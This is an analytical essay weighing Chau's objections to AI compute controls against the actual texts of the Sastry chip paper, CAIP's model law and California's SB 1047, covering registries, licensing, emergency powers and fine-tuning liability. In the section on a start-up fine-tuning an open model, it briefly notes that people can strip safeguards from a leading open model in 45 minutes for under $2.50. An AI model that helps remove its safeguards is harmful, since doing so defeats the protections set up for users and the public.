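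A cluster of chips for training a frontier model is hard to hide. In 2024 it could contain tens of thousands of chips, fill a building the size of several football fields and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Officials can count the chips and measure their speed, and a chip's owner can cut off a user by disconnecting it. A few companies also control the supply. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

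Data and algorithms, by contrast, are files and ideas that anyone can easily copy once they are published, and a government has no physical object to count or switch off. Sastry and colleagues recalled that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chau concluded that a government can restrict hardware by dealing with a few suppliers, but to restrict algorithms it has to threaten people with arrest for posting research or code online. A full crackdown on AI would therefore take vastly more force than a limit on chips.

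Chau then accused Sastry and colleagues of wanting the full crackdown anyway. He quoted a passage in which they expect rules on the use of AI as well as on its development, and claimed that much of the paper describes the "total surveillance and control over engineers and researchers" that this would take. He misread the passage. They cited the difficulty of tracking every copy of a model as a reason to step in earlier, while a company is still training it. They wrote that regulating every use of AI was neither feasible nor desirable, and that civil liberties rightly limit what governments can do to control people's talent.

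### From a chip registry to a veto

One idea in the paper is an international registry of AI chips. Manufacturers and dealers would report each transfer, every chip might carry an identifier, and auditors could look for missing chips. Chau thinks that a state that demands to know everything about an activity will "inevitably" demand power over it, and he doubts that officials would use the registry only to prevent a rogue AI. In the first essay, he warned that regulators might end up using AI companies to censor people, as he believes happened with social media.

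"Inevitably" is too strong, since governments register cars without confiscating them. But a list does make later control easier, and Sastry and colleagues described two forms it could take. A chip might stop working when its licence from a regulator expired. A large training run might start only after several parties, such as a government and independent auditors, had approved it with cryptographic keys. Sastry and colleagues compared this requirement to the locks on nuclear weapons.

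They also described a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the best AI chips at market price, then sell or lease them at whatever pace it judged safe. In one illustration, officials let buyers have half of each order and keep the rest for at least six months. Chau saw no real difference between this and nationalising the chip supply. The comparison is fair because, although the factories would stay in private hands, a company that needed chips would hardly notice the difference.

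Chau was wrong to treat such ideas as the authors' programme. They presented the ideas as illustrations, said they disagreed widely about which, if any, were desirable, and warned that a reserve might give officials excessive power. Chau also wrote that they mentioned the danger of total state control in one paragraph and offered nothing to prevent it, but they proposed several safeguards. They said rules should exempt small-scale computing, protect privacy, apply only where punishment after the fact would come too late, and be reviewed at least once a year. They also said courts, inspectors and whistleblowers should be able to hold the regulator in check.

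Some of these safeguards may not last. The authors hoped that chips might one day let a regulator check whether a user was following the rules without revealing anything else. One researcher spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

The exemption for small users is also fragile, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation each year. Biden's executive order set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation above which its rule applied. Sastry and colleagues estimated that this much computation would cost at least $100 million. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, then after seven years a model of the same ability would take less than a hundredth as much and cost under $1 million,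 even if chips got no cheaper. A regulator who still feared that model would have to either lower the threshold, which would bring universities and start-ups under the rule, or give up on controlling the model.

Sastry and colleagues preferred to leave small computers alone and use the large, regulated ones to develop defences, for example against new pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to lower a threshold as algorithms improved. They also warned of "regulatory creep", in which officials keep widening their definition of a dangerous ability until the rules overburden AI development. Chau's weaker claim, that enforcement could spread beyond its original purpose, is therefore sound, and the people he was criticising had made much of the case for it. How likely that is depends on each law's powers and limits.

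### A cap on computing power

Chau was kinder to effective altruists in his second essay than in his first. He wrote that they usually look for solutions in good faith, and that many of them would restrict freedom only to prevent extinction. He worries more about other groups, which he thinks want the restrictions for their own sake and use AI as an excuse. Even in 2023, he credited Anderljung and colleagues with a "competent" plan aimed at companies, and contrasted them with "AI ethics" campaigners, who he said would police what ordinary people write and draw with AI. He gave no evidence of these groups' motives. Deborah Raji, who studies the harms of existing AI, shares his dislike of licences, so the "AI ethics" camp is less uniform than he suggests.

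Chau criticised the chip paper as a concession to such groups. It discussed subsidised computing power for universities, nonprofits and poorer countries, which he called central planning with no connection to preventing a rogue AI. But one purpose of the subsidies was to stop a few companies from holding most of the computing power, and Chau also fears that kind of concentration.

Chau thinks the best compromise in theory between effective altruists and their opponents is a compute cap, a limit on computing power that applies equally to every company. Officials can count operations objectively, whereas a licensing agency can favour established companies over start-ups. He expects politics to prevent such a cap, and cites public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. He left the details for another article, but presumably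 he means that large companies would lobby for exemptions and officials would gain influence by granting them.

Chau's support for a cap suggests that he objects more to officials' discretion than to limits themselves. A licence allows a company that passes the tests to build a larger model, while a hard cap stops everyone at the same size. But a cap also conflicts with his own argument about registries, because a government enforcing one would have to know who owns large numbers of chips and how much computation those chips are doing. By Chau's reasoning, a state with this information will soon want more.

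## Do the bills bear out the charge?

The papers on frontier models and chips described many powers without recommending them. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put its recommendations into a draft federal law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which it announced on 9 April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By that summer, no member of Congress had sponsored the draft.

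### What CAIP's model law would have allowed

Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, went through the act clause by clause in *RTFB*. The act would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years.

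The agency would sort AI systems by how dangerous they might be. At first, a system trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what the leading models of early 2024 had used, would count as low-concern and face no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan, test the system every month, and stop training if the system scored 80% on any of the benchmarks that marked a system as high-concern. High-concern systems would be those at or near the frontier, or those with an ability that could pose a major security risk. The agency would have a year to define an even more dangerous class, and 30 months to write the rules for releasing such systems.

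A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the finished model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its release to users. Any substantial change would require a new application. Panels of three officials would score each application within 60 days, and a company could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The score would depend partly on the applicant's "reputation", which Mowshowitz feared officials could use to shut out newcomers or punish a company they disliked. Chau prefers a flat cap on computing power to a licence because a licence gives officials this kind of discretion.

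A developer who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, or who defied an emergency order, could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a lesser crime, punishable by six months to a year in jail. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer without proving carelessness, and the developer could not use the model being open-source as a defense. The government would also track high-performance AI chips.

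In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI altogether for up to a year. Only Congress could extend these measures. Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency, but saw no other way to stop a dangerous system in time. He supported most of the act's main ideas, though he thought some thresholds were too low and the liability rules probably went too far.

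### Chilson's criticism and CAIP's reply

Chau's main essay against California's SB 1047 did not mention CAIP's act. The best-known attack on the act came from Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Chilson called the emergency powers "dictatorial" and said the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons. He also objected that anyone who bought, gave away or transported a single listed chip without the right form would commit a crime.

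CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the act explicitly exempted weather models. Neither man described the clause quite accurately. It listed weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars among the uses whose developers could apply on a form of less than two pages, which is a small burden but not an exemption.

Chilson also wrote that open-source projects would have to verify the identity of every user. Green-Lowe answered that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which doesn't address identity verification. Chilson was wrong about low-concern models, which faced no restrictions, but nearly right about high-concern ones, because the agency would score applicants on whether they knew their customers and could trace and shut down the system. Nobody can do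 that with a model that strangers have downloaded. Mowshowitz concluded that no such model could pass, and he approved of that outcome.

Chilson said the administrator could shut down the industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe corrected this to two months, which is still a long time for one official to close an industry. After that, the order would lapse unless the president approved it.

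Chilson had a stronger case on the clauses that weakened outside checks. If Congress struck down one of the agency's rules, the agency could reissue it after changing a single threshold or penalty by 20%. If the agency made a definition stricter, a court could overturn the change only if the agency had exceeded its authority or clear and convincing evidence showed that no major security risk would follow. Mowshowitz wanted the 20% clause removed.

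These clauses are the best evidence for Chau's charge in any of the documents he and his allies have attacked. "Dictatorial" goes too far, because a government with this law would still have elections, courts and a Senate that could reject the administrator. But the act was meant to free a powerful regulator from much of the supervision that Congress and the courts normally provide.

A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a milder version. Private auditors would test the largest systems, and a smaller federal office would review the audits and issue permits for release. The new act exempted AI with narrow uses and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. It kept the emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans.

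He also said that CAIP was not calling for a pause in AI development but wanted the government to be able to impose one. Officials could not do that without knowing who owned the chips, so CAIP wanted reports on chip sales and data centres. Chau had warned that a state with a chip registry would come to want control over AI, and CAIP intended the registry partly to make such control possible.

### Who paid for CAIP

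CAIP's act is probably the emergency-powers bill that Chau attributed to organisations funded by Moskovitz, but the group's finances don't fit his account well. Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that several donors, whom he did not name, had given six-figure sums the year before after calls of only half an hour. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other possible donors turned down his requests for money. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe warned that without new money he would have to lay off all ten staff at the end of the month and close the group.

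Green-Lowe had been an effective altruist for 15 years, so Chau can fairly link the act to the movement. But the network's richest funder turned away the group with the most ambitious bill, which would be unlikely if the network were as coordinated as he suggests. Some donors told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. This suggests that opinions spread quickly among a small group of funders. That is a loose kind of coordination, though here it worked against the people who wanted the strictest law.

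CAIP's account also contains better evidence of influence on legislation than Bordelon found for the Horizon fellows. Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, and said that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their AI bills, including stronger powers for a safety office. None of the bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington custom. CAIP lobbied under its own name, but voters had no way to know which bills it had helped to write.

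### Chau's campaign against SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Wiener and the legislature amended the bill repeatedly, so some of Chau's claims were true of one draft but not the next.

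Chau made his main case in From the New World after the Senate vote. He wrote that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". The Alliance went further in its appeal to the public, describing a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, with "police powers" to jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

The threat of prison came from a clause on perjury. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a planned model would have no hazardous abilities. Chau complained that this forced companies to choose between the risk of a felony charge and a long compliance process. He had a point, because developers had to judge a model's abilities before it existed. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024),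 called the arrangement confusing and proposed abolishing the exemption.

But nobody would have gone to prison for a wrong prediction. Under the June text, a developer who made a mistake in good faith would have complied with the exemption rule if it reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped running the model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false. The division would have had no police powers. It would have reviewed developers' certifications and advised the attorney general, who could then have sued.

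Chau also warned that the bill would cover start-ups, because it applied to any model with "similar or greater performance" to one trained with 10²⁶ operations. The bill the Senate passed did include this test, so a start-up that found a cheaper way to build an equally good model could have fallen under rules meant for very large companies. Wiener then dropped the test and, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained, added a condition that the computing power must cost more than $100 million. The text of 5 June already contained the change, which also addressed Chau's complaint that falling chip prices would bring in more companies every year, since models whose training cost fell below that threshold would not be covered.

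Chau's example for "derivative models", meaning copies and modified versions of an existing model, was an AI that writes a friendly introductory email. He argued that the AI's developer could be liable if a criminal added a link to malicious software. The June text doesn't support this example, because it covered only catastrophic harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model, and anybody can write a friendly email.

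The example was weak, but it pointed to a serious problem, which the Assembly committee also noticed. The bill would have held the original developer responsible until someone else had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). That is nearly a third of the computation needed for the smallest model the bill covered. Yet OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Leaked figures suggest that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining by others.

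### The sponsors and the final bill

Chau called the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, "SBF-funded", referring to Sam Bankman-Fried. That had been true. Lawyers for FTX, Bankman-Fried's bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, said in 2023 that it had paid CAIS $6.5 million the year before. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Wiener introduced the bill. Open Philanthropy was the more relevant donor by 2024, having given CAIS about $5 million in late 2022 and more in 2023. Chau was therefore closer to the truth in August 2024, when he wrote that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries at CAIS.

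Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, credited CAIS and the other two sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, with much of the bill's detail and support. Wiener had also attended San Francisco salons in 2023 where researchers and activists discussed the future of AI. So, as Chau said, people worried about catastrophic AI helped shape the bill, though they did so openly.

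However, they were not a united bloc. The bill's registered supporters included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the California council of the Service Employees International Union. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, asked for a change that let the attorney general sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Brookings judged that this greatly reduced the protection the bill offered.

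In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, Chau acknowledged some of the August amendments. He called it a real improvement that civil penalties had replaced the threat of perjury charges, but objected that fines could still bankrupt "any individual or small company". A first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model. A fine that large would ruin most individuals, but individuals do not train models that expensive.

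He also said that the legislature had only renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models, but the June amendments had provided for both, with the board supervising the division. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the final bill kept a board but narrowed its job to updating the thresholds and issuing guidance, and developers would send their yearly compliance statements to the attorney general. Chau was right that a state body would still help decide which models the law covered.

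The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Transformer had disputed the Alliance's claims about police powers and jail earlier that year, and reported that Wiener denied Chau's claim that the bill had been "fast tracked". The same article documented Chau's remarks on race and women, including his statements that the United States is a "Black Supremacist country" and that many young women are "literally undateable". The Tarbell Center, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, now publishes Transformer, so the outlet has a tie to donors whom Chau attacks. The bill's text nonetheless supports Transformer's account of it.

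### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a small start-up downloads an open model and spends $50,000 fine-tuning it as a general office assistant. The original developer spent $200 million on training, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same price per operation, the start-up uses 5 × 10²² operations.

Under CAIP's 2024 act, this start-up's model would probably have counted as high-concern because of its size, so the company would have needed permits to hold the weights, train the model further and offer it to customers. Its founders could have faced up to a year in jail for going ahead without them. A company that built a fraud detector instead could have used the short form. The start-up might have had no model to download, since the original developer could hardly have obtained a permit to publish the weights, though the act exempted systems that already existed. The 2025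 act would have imposed no requirements on either company, because both spent less than $1 billion.

No version of SB 1047 would have regulated the start-up. Under the bill the Senate passed, the original developer stayed responsible however much anyone else altered the model. The text of 5 June shifted responsibility once fine-tuning used more than a quarter of the original computation. That threshold was 1,000 times the computation the start-up used, and the committee's limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations was 600 times the start-up's computation. The final bill covered fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million, which was 200 times the start-up's budget.

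The bill could still have hurt the start-up indirectly. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with its model, and people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A cautious company might therefore have decided not to publish its model. Chau predicted that start-ups would have far fewer models to modify, which is a better argument than his warnings about prison. The bill's effect would have depended on how much it added to existing negligence law, which, as Brookings noted, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care.
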